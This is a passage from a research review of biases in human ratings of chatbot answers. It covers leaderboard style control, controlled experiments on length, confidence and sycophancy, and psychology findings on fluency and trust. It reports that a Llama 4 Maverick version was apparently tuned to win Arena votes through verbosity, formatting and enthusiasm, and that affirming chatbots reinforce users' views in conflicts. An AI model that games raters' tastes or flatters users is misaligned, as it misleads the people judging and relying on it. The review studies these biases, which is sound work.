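These percentages do not adjust for length, and GPT-4o mini labelled which answer fitted each principle. Even so, the results agree with the features that Movva and colleagues learned with a different method. Raters in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM rejected vague answers about three-quarters of the time and chose the longer-winded answer at almost the same rate. A definitive stance helped in Chatbot Arena but made almost no difference in PRISM, where raters favoured neutrality and Chatbot Arena's voters did not. Even the recurring preferences vary in size. In AlpacaEval, the overly lengthy answer won only 52.2% of its pairs, the weakest length effect of the three datasets, while numbered lists won 73.4%, the strongest formatting effect.

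## Votes on public chatbot leaderboards compared with paid ratings

Paid raters might favour long answers because of something in the job, such as the instructions or a wish to look thorough. People who vote on public leaderboards have no employer or rubric, so if they favour long answers about as strongly, the job is unlikely to be the cause.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types a prompt and sees two replies side by side from models the site chooses. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or marking both replies as bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, according to Caoui's *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025).

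The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one score per chatbot. LMArena, the company that runs the site, multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. This rescaling does not affect the order.

A chatbot that writes long replies could climb such a ranking without giving better answers. In August 2024 the site's researchers therefore introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains. It adds style terms to the formula:

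$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}, \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the chatbots' scores, $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in answer A, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly votes depend on that feature. The first four features were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression can separate the effect of length from that of the chatbot because the same two chatbots differ in length by different amounts on different prompts. If a chatbot wins more often when its reply is much longer than its opponent's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

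Dividing by the sum makes the gap proportional, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS does not define the "normalize" step, but it almost certainly means dividing by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical gap between two answers. Without that step, one unit would be the gap between an answer and an empty answer, and LMSYS's comparisons of coefficients across features would not make sense.

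### Length, formatting and tone in Arena votes

In April 2025 the site extended the method to include the number of emojis in a reply and its tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five classes (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

| Style feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Coefficient, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
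| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | Not included | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | Not included | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | Not included | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | Not included | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | Not included | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | Not included | −0.0034 |

Length has the largest effect in both versions. If two chatbots are equally strong, the one with a one-unit advantage in length has a $1/(1+e^{-0.2381})$, or about 56%, chance of winning. A two-unit advantage raises this to 62%. A one-unit advantage in headers gives a 50.7% chance.

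The table probably understates the importance of formatting. Headers, lists and bold text tend to appear together and in long answers, so their effects are hard to separate from each other and from that of length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the sum of the three formatting coefficients rose from 0.074 to 0.211. Movva and colleagues found a larger formatting effect in Arena votes even at equal length, but they did not adjust for which chatbot wrote the answer. If stronger chatbots also format more, some of that effect is due to the strength of the chatbot rather than the formatting.

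Style control changed some chatbots' ranks considerably. In August 2024, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. With the controls for tone and emojis, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to insult them. These rates don't adjust for length or for the chatbot, and the small coefficients suggest that much of the advantage comes from those differences. The rates also don't measure agreement, because the classifier was told to ignore the user's messages and would count a warm reply as positive even if it corrected the user.

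Caoui, an economist, analysed votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 with a different model, which adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer and lets tastes vary between voters and prompts. Longer answers did better in every category of prompt. But Caoui estimated that voters' tastes varied so widely that, on an average prompt, between a quarter and a third of them would prefer the shorter answer. Caoui also found a preference for replies with emojis, where Chen and colleagues found none. One analysis recorded whether a reply had any emojis and the other counted them, which may explain the difference.

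Caoui and LMSYS concede that longer answers may also be more complete or better reasoned, in which case style control removes credit the chatbot earned.

### Citations in Search Arena

Search Arena, a tab on the same site, covered chatbots that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,652 votes collected there over seven weeks from users in 136 countries. The length coefficient was 0.334, which means that an answer one unit longer than its rival had about a 58% chance of winning. For prompts that asked for a simple fact, the coefficient was 0.156, or a 54% chance. Voters therefore favored longer answers less on the prompts where extra length has least to add.

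Voters also preferred answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split about 800 conversations into claims paired with their cited pages and judge whether each page supported its claim. Voters apparently favored irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 respectively.

This is a correlation in a small subset, and a language model did the judging. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been more useful because they drew on more sources. But the correlation fits what Bai and colleagues saw in Anthropic's paid workers, who often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A citation makes an answer look checked, and neither the voters nor the paid workers had much reason to follow the link.

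### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, the leaderboard site was testing a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. The site later released the experimental version's answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had a language model compare each pair of answers.

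The Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, used more bold and italic text in at least 96%, and sounded more enthusiastic in at least 95%. It also engaged more with the user and was less formal. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences.

Almost all of these changes go in a direction that Arena voters reward, so the model looks as if Meta tuned it to win votes. The comparison cannot establish what Meta intended, and a chattier model might also have suited Meta's own apps. The model's fall in rank after controlling for style and tone is further evidence that they had raised its position. *From Lists to Emojis* warns more generally that a language model can climb Chatbot Arena by exploiting a taste for lists, links, bold text and emojis.

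Other chatbots changed in the same direction, but more gradually. In Caoui's data, the average reply grew from 563 tokens in mid-2024 to 995 in mid-2025, the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18, and the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%. Harder prompts and more capable models could account for some of the extra length, but they are less likely to explain the more positive tone.

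### A leaderboard run by a data vendor

Scale AI, which supplied raters for OpenAI's summarisation project and the HelpSteer datasets, also runs its own leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between their current model and another, with both names hidden. Users can decline before seeing either reply.

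An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the rest were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. This is the largest length effect in any of the human data so far, but 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, a far bigger gap than most raters see. The percentages are also unadjusted, so some of the longer answers may have won because a strong model wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, ranked first without style control and fourth once Scale AI adjusted for length.

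Users also preferred richer formatting. OpenAI's o3, which often left its text unformatted, rose from 9th to 5th when the ranking adjusted for formatting alone.

Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain the pattern. Other researchers expect the opposite, and nobody has shown which is right. Caoui found that reasoning models, which are slow, did worse with Arena voters than their benchmark scores would predict. He suspects impatience, but could not test this directly because Arena's public vote data does not include loading times. Termignon and colleagues, who run the French government's compar:IA, also think that slow replies may put voters off.

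It is unclear whether Showdown's users are volunteers, because Scale AI does not state whether it paid them. The company classified their education from their résumés, which suggests that many had applied to it for work. It also verified their identities and allowed each person one account. About 89% had a college degree, and the median age was 31. Showdown is useful as a second platform with its own recruitment and interface, but its users can't be classed as either volunteers or paid raters.

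compar:IA has a clearer status. Its voters receive no payment, ranking or badge, and don't need an account. About 89% of their prompts are in French, and many of the voters come through schools and universities. Termignon and colleagues expect that voters favour longer, more confident and more conversational answers, but they have not measured any of these effects. The votes are public, so anyone could fit the style-control formula to them. That would be a good test of whether length bias holds among French-speaking volunteers.

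### Voters and paid raters on the same measures

In an ideal comparison, paid raters would relabel several thousand Arena pairs, and researchers would fit one regression to both sets of labels. The closest studies are small and report only how often the labels agree.

In *BigCodeArena* (2025), which collects votes on computer code, two experienced programmers relabelled 470 sessions without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the voters 80% and 86% of the time and with each other 83% of the time, so voters agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did. But the programmers had to run the code and try out the result, and judging working code depends less on taste than judging prose does. In Search Arena, three experts reviewed 100 pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the voters 68% of the time, which is close to the rate at which paid raters agreed with each other on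 the older datasets. Neither study reports whether the experts were less drawn to long answers than the voters were.

The only available evidence on the size of the biases comes from voters and paid raters who judged different answers. The closest match is for length, where the test from *Inverse Constitutional AI* found almost the same preference among Chatbot Arena's unpaid voters and PRISM's paid raters.

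If length gaps are roughly normally distributed, the style-control coefficient of 0.2381 per standard deviation means that the longer of two answers from equally strong chatbots wins about 55% of the time. OpenAI's paid raters chose the longer of two Reddit summaries by the same model about as often. The match is partly coincidence, since those summaries were all short, but the comparison gives little sign that paying raters causes the preference for longer answers.

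In a third comparison, Findeis and colleagues applied their measure of trait strength to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs judged by hired raters, some of them experts. The raters' preference for verbose answers was about twice as strong as that of Arena's voters, which at first seems a large difference.

| Trait of the answer | Arena votes, in points | Arena votes, adjusted for ties | MultiPref raters, in points |
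|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +16 | +26 | +30 to +37 |
| More structured formatting | +17 | +27 | +22 to +26 |
| More concise | −9 | −14 | −26 to −32 |

Much of the gap may come from the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons. The measure counts a vote without a winner as no preference, and in Caoui's figures for the same period, 37.5% of English votes had no winner. To adjust for this, the middle column divides by the remaining 62.5%, assuming the sample had the usual share of such votes. After this adjustment, the two groups look alike on formatting and fairly close on verbosity, although hired raters still disliked concise answers about twice as much. Ties in MultiPref would widen the gap again. Even so, hired raters preferred length at least as strongly as volunteers did, so removing the pay and the instructions does not remove the bias.

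Caoui's analysis of wording can be compared with the older label counts of Zhou and colleagues, because both separated plain statements from confident ones. With length, formatting and the chatbot held equal, a tentative reply would beat a neutral one about 45% of the time, and an assertive reply would beat a neutral one 47% to 49% of the time. Both rates are within about two percentage points of those in the older, mostly paid labels. Both groups of raters penalised doubt and did not reward emphasis. However, Caoui's tentative category includes replies such as "I don't know", so it also mixes doubtful wording with failure to answer, which Arena voters dislike for other reasons.

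Excluding ties, the volunteer voters preferred agreement about as strongly as Anthropic's paid workers did. Voters and paid raters differ more on tone, as Arena's voters like informality and PRISM's raters don't.

Most researchers who study public votes, including LMSYS, Caoui, and Findeis and colleagues, use the same site, so their agreement is weak evidence about voters elsewhere. Showdown is the main independent check, and it supports only the findings on length and formatting.

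### What votes cannot show

People decide for themselves whether to vote on public leaderboards. Caoui says Arena's users include many researchers, engineers and early adopters. About 21% of their English prompts concerned mathematics or coding, compared with 5% to 12% on ChatGPT. compar:IA collects no information about age, education or occupation, so nobody can reweight its votes to match the French population.

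Visitors also choose whether to vote. Search Arena recorded 24,069 conversations but 12,652 votes. If people vote mainly when they immediately prefer one answer, the votes will overstate the influence of features visible at a glance. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some voters don't read both answers.

Because voters write their own prompts, a difference between two leaderboards may reflect what people asked. Some people write prompts only to test the chatbots, and they may judge the replies more severely, or more playfully, than replies they need for work.

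Votes are weakest as evidence about accuracy. People often ask about things they don't know, and they don't have to check the reply before voting. Arena's voters did favour answers that a language model judged more factually correct. But Findeis and colleagues found that the model agreed with human graders on which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model also tended to rate the same answers as correct, verbose and confident. Voters may therefore have been partly favouring answers that looked correct, and the votes alone can't show how often they chose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one.

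Style control does not solve these problems, because it can adjust only for measured features. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and said it hoped to run trials of length and formatting in which the site would randomly choose which version of an answer a voter sees.

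## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

Preference labels alone can't isolate the effect of one feature. To do that, an experimenter can make two versions of the same answer, $r^{+}$ with more of a feature and $r^{-}$ with less, and ask raters to choose. The effect of the feature is then

$$\tau = \Pr(r^{+} \text{ beats } r^{-}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

averaged over many prompts. If only the feature differs, a nonzero $\tau$ must come from the feature, because the experimenter decided which version would have it.

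It is hard to change one feature of an answer without also changing its content. Extra words nearly always add some information, and adding "perhaps" changes what a sentence claims. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their reliance experiment by showing only an answer's opening words, but raters can't judge the quality of an answer they can't see. Other researchers have had to use complete answers and accept some change in content.

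### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of answers with instructions hidden from the raters. Five models answered how-to questions, summarised news articles and wrote product descriptions. Some instructions told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain, and others told it to use simple or technical language. The raters were native English speakers from Prolific. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Together they judged 1,500 answers.

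A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error. The table excludes refusals, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
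| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found factual errors in twice as large a share of assertive answers as of cautious ones, but raters marked such errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. Raters also marked fewer assertive answers than cautious ones as misreporting something in the prompt (2.6% vs. 8.5%), while the researchers found this error in more assertive answers than cautious ones (19.3% vs. 14.6%).

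Raters missed most errors even when the model had no special instruction. They were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers (they earned £0.60 per pair, at a median of more than £13 an hour). They also had to look for several other kinds of error in that time, so many of them probably judged accuracy by tone.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Judging by their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction, and they knew what they were testing for. They acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. Still, the raters' and researchers' figures move in opposite directions, which is hard to explain unless tone affected the raters.

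The evidence on overall quality is weaker. Rated quality correlated 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because the third group scored how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer tends to be persuasive whatever its tone.

Comparing the instructions is more informative than the correlation. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, and the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. This fits the preference labels, in which raters penalised doubt and gave little or no reward for emphasis. But the cautious instruction also changed the content, raising the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts. In one example, a user asked how to make sloe gin and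 the cautious model described how to make ordinary gin, which raters had good reason to mark down. The researchers checked how much the content changed for factual errors, but not for quality.

In another part of the study, raters sometimes saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They marked more factual errors in these answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decide early whether an answer is good and then judge the details to match. In the same data, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did.

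### Pairs that differ in length, structure or jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding content fixed. GPT-4o wrote an answer, then rewrote it to increase one feature, such as its length, while changing nothing else. It then rewrote the new version to reduce that feature again. Raters compared the two rewritten versions without seeing the original. Both versions therefore had the traces that rewriting leaves, such as smoother phrasing.

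The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. Most of the judges were Prolific workers who had passed a test for AI-related tasks and had to justify every choice in writing. The vagueness pairs concerned research on language technology, so the researchers judged those themselves. The next table shows the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the majority chose the version with more of the feature, and the average for four reward models.

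| Feature increased | People chose that version | Reward models chose that version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure, such as lists | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less than people |
| Vagueness | Well below the reward models' rate | About 61% |

The length result is the most direct evidence on length bias so far, and it suggests that people don't like length for its own sake. When the extra words added little, people preferred the shorter answer in two out of three pairs. Much of the advantage of longer answers in ordinary labels therefore probably comes from their content, as Hu and colleagues argued from their experiments with GPT-4.

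There are reasons not to take this as the last word. Someone who sees two nearly identical answers side by side, and has to explain a choice in writing, will notice padding more easily than a hurried rater comparing two unrelated answers. The individual preferences were also weak. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs. Majority voting makes a weak preference look stronger, because if each vote favours the shorter answer with probability $p$, the majority favours it with probability

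$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A majority rate of 66% then corresponds to a $p$ of only 0.61. Most preference datasets record single votes, so 61% is the fairer figure to compare with them.

Length may affect trust even when it doesn't affect preference. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but did not make the answers more accurate. Participants estimated whether an answer was right and did not compare padded and unpadded versions of it. A rater who can't check two competing answers is in a similar position, and might still favor a padded answer when the two say different things.

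Analysing preference labels alone can be misleading, as the results for jargon show. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer contained jargon, it was labelled the better answer 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. A likely explanation is that technical answers in ordinary data often contain more expertise, which raters value despite the jargon. Skywork also combines several datasets with different prompts and labels, so some of the gap may be unrelated to jargon.

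For lists, the error went the other way. The labels favoured the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one, well below the roughly 90% in the experiment. The experimental figure is by far the strongest human preference in the study. It confirms that structure itself can sway a choice, but not that the preference is a bias. In the published appendix, the instruction for removing structure is the one for removing agreeable language, probably because of a copying error. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the two versions would have differed in the wrong feature.

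The reward models chose the longer version about 26 percentage points more often than people did, and the version with more jargon about 27 points more often. They chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs, when random choices would give 50%. Three commercial chatbots used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Studies that replace human judges with such models would overstate how much people like agreement, at least of the kind in these pairs.

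### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* covers formatting in more detail, but its controlled comparisons involve no human raters. The researchers removed a feature such as bold text from answers that contained it, then had GPT-4 Turbo and several reward models judge 200 pairs for each feature. Their human evidence is a set of 49,865 answer pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | Share of answers voters preferred | Share of answers voters rejected | GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature |
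|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Emojis | 0.73% | 0.62% | 86.8% |

These shares imply that voters preferred about 63% of the answers with bold text, 55% of those with lists and 54% of those with emojis. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160 for the others, and these figures don't separate the effect of formatting from the effects of length or the chatbot's strength. The researchers conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis. That may be right, but fewer than 700 of the answers contained an emoji, so people could still have a modest preference in either direction.

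The last column is a reason for caution about AI judges more than evidence about people. The researchers could have tested bold text and emojis the way Bharadwaj and colleagues tested lists, by showing the same pairs to human raters.

### Affirmation in personal conflicts

The sycophancy pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are a mild test of agreement. They used invented questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top. The raters had not written the questions and may not have shared the opinions. With only 85 untied pairs, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a result near 50% is compatible with the 59% found in the labels of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

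Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested a stronger kind of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct, and imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to affirm or disapprove.

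The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
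| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated affirming replies 9% to 15% better and were more willing to come back. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict gives some reason to call the affirmation unwarranted, and most label analyses lack this information. However, the verdict is only as reliable as the forum's moral norms, and the live conflicts had no outside verdict.

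Unlike the rewritten pairs, these experiments deliberately vary content, comparing an affirming reply with a disapproving one that gives different advice. Without a neutral reply, the results can't show whether people reward affirmation or punish criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval, which makes a truly neutral reply hard to write.

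One comparison in the second experiment kept the wording of the reply the same. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had. This difference is about as large as the effect of affirmation in the other two experiments, so quality ratings can change substantially without any change in the answer.

People may accept agreement more readily when it doesn't look like an attempt to please them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) randomly assigned 224 people to chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted their stance to the user or kept it consistent. Adapting the stance raised trust and perceived authenticity when the chatbot was neutral, but lowered both when it was complimentary.

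This would help reconcile the two larger studies, since Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly added agreeable wording, while Cheng and colleagues changed the verdict. Stanford University's (2026) account of the Science study adds that chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. Participants apparently couldn't tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable. In one case the user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, and the model attributed this to a wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". A rater watching for flattery could easily miss the approval in that answer.

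### Whether liking a chatbot predicts a rater's label

Participants in the experiments on affirmation each rated one kind of reply instead of choosing between two, so comparing their ratings with preference labels requires a common scale. The published confidence interval for the live chat implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a random participant in the affirming group gave a higher rating than a random participant in the disapproving group is

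$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.46}{\sqrt{2}\times 1.4}\right) \approx 0.59$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That happens to equal the rate at which the more agreeable answer won in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. So the two kinds of evidence are at least compatible in size, although the match is partly luck. Some people give high ratings to everything, and this variation disappears when one person compares two answers, which could push the figure well above 59%.

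Seeing both answers could also reduce raters' preference for the affirming one, because they would see what it left out. Participants who talked only to the affirming chatbot never read the case for the other side, and exploratory analyses found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

Persuasion may explain part of the higher rating, which further complicates the comparison. Affirmation raised participants' belief that they were in the right by about twice as much as it raised their rating of the reply, and anyone the chatbot had convinced would naturally think it gave good advice. Raters who judge a single reply to a stranger's question have less opportunity to be persuaded in this way.

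However, people do not seem to need a personal stake to favour affirmation. The effect on rated quality was at least as large in the imagined dilemmas as in the participants' own conflicts. Paid raters who judge other people's prompts could therefore favour affirmation too, particularly if they put themselves in the user's place, as the imagined dilemmas required.

Preference labels don't record whether a person would return to the chatbot. That willingness matters to a company that measures repeat use, and it could lead the company to reward agreeable chatbots even if raters comparing answers side by side were indifferent. To test whether raters are indifferent, researchers could ask people to describe a real conflict, then have half of them choose between an affirming and a disapproving reply and show the other half only one of the two. None of these experiments did this.

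## What psychology found about length, fluency, confidence and flattery

Psychologists studied how people respond to length, confidence and flattery for decades before chatbots existed. Their participants judged messages, advisers and advertising, so rating interfaces, vendors and chatbots can't have caused the results. If the biases seen in preference data also appear in these experiments, they are probably common to people in general. However, most of the experiments measured something other than a choice between two answers, such as trust in a number or willingness to follow advice.

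### Length as a sign of strength

People who can't or won't weigh an argument often fall back on a heuristic, a simple rule that usually works well enough. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) explains how people may learn the rule that length implies strength if the strong messages they have met were usually longer and more detailed. The paper cites as evidence an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in which participants who seemed to rely on heuristics agreed more with a message that gave nine arguments than with one that gave three.

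Personal relevance makes people read more carefully. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments, the expertise of its source and whether the topic mattered to the participants. Argument quality influenced attitudes most when the topic mattered to participants, and the source's expertise did when it didn't. By this account, a paid rater judging answers to a stranger's question would rely more on surface features than a user who needs the answer.

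Petty and Cacioppo's result is hard to apply to length bias because nine arguments give the reader more reasons than three, not just more words. The result fits a preference for more points better than a preference for more words, so it is compatible with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people rejected padding. School essays have the same ambiguity, since longer ones tend to get higher marks but may also say more.

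*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* describes an experiment suggesting that the "strong" and "weak" arguments used in research on this model differed in valence (roughly, how favourable they were) as well as in strength. Participants who seemed to detect poor reasoning may partly have been reacting to less attractive claims. So a rater with a personal stake might read closely and still miss a factual error.

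### Statements that are easy to read

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. According to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021), it depends on factors such as the print font, the contrast between text and background, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to see. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in easily visible blue or red and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the easily visible statements true more often. The colour of the text has no bearing on where a city is, so this is a purer case of bias than anything in the research on length.

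The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect. A meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that statements people had encountered before seemed truer by about 0.49 standard deviations. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) also reported an effect of contrast.

People can unlearn the link between fluency and truth, at least in part. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught participants to associate easy processing with falsehood. Participants learned this more easily from colour contrast than from repetition, and those who learned it from contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. Raters who never find out which answers were false cannot unlearn the link this way.

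Two chatbot answers shown together normally share a font and a colour, so the original effect hardly applies to them. Headings and lists might work in a similar way, though unlike colour they can also make an answer more useful. The repetition effect may matter more. Stating the main claim at both the start and the end of a long answer could make the answer more believable without adding information. None of these experiments tested repetition within a single answer.

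### Why people trust confident advisers

Thomas and McFadyen (1995) proposed a confidence heuristic, in which people treat information as more reliable when the speaker sounds sure. Their model assumes a social norm that people express only as much confidence as they feel. The heuristic is sensible when speakers follow that norm and their confidence matches what they know.

A short calculation shows how much a rater could gain from it. Suppose two answers contradict each other and exactly one is right. If confident answers are right with probability $a$, hesitant ones with probability $b$, and their errors are otherwise independent, then

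$$\Pr(\text{confident answer is right}) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, the confident answer is right 73% of the time, so a rater who cannot check the answers should pick it. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the figure is 50% and tone carries no information about which answer is right. Training a chatbot to sound sure of everything brings $a$ closer to $b$, but raters may keep the habit of trusting confidence that they learned from people.

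Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge even when this misleads them. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was.

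### How feedback changes the effect

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied an adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy and what participants could learn about that accuracy. The task was to estimate people's weight from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants made a guess, received advice such as "65% confident" in a ten-pound range, and could then revise. The researchers measured persuasiveness as the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

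$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. The confident adviser was 95% sure on average and the cautious one 30%. Participants rated the confident adviser as more credible than the cautious one when the advice was accurate (4.00 to 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when it was inaccurate (2.23 to 2.84). Confidence did not significantly affect persuasiveness.

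The second study had 377 participants. Some received free feedback, some received none, and the rest could exchange one lottery ticket per photograph for feedback.

| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility, confident minus cautious | Persuasiveness, confident | Persuasiveness, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | −0.22 (not significant) | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | +0.34 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
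| For sale | Not significant | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people moved their estimates almost all the way to the confident adviser's, whether or not the adviser was right. This was reasonable, because they knew the advisers had seen full-body pictures, and a stated confidence of 95% is a better reason to move than one of 30%. But the stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and they had no way to learn this from the task.

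People also checked less when their adviser was confident. Participants who had five chances to buy feedback bought it an average of 0.63 times when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was cautious. The same tendency could help explain why the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study, who were supposed to look facts up, missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

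Confidence can count against people once others see them make an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In one, according to the British Psychological Society, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence of how well a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy.

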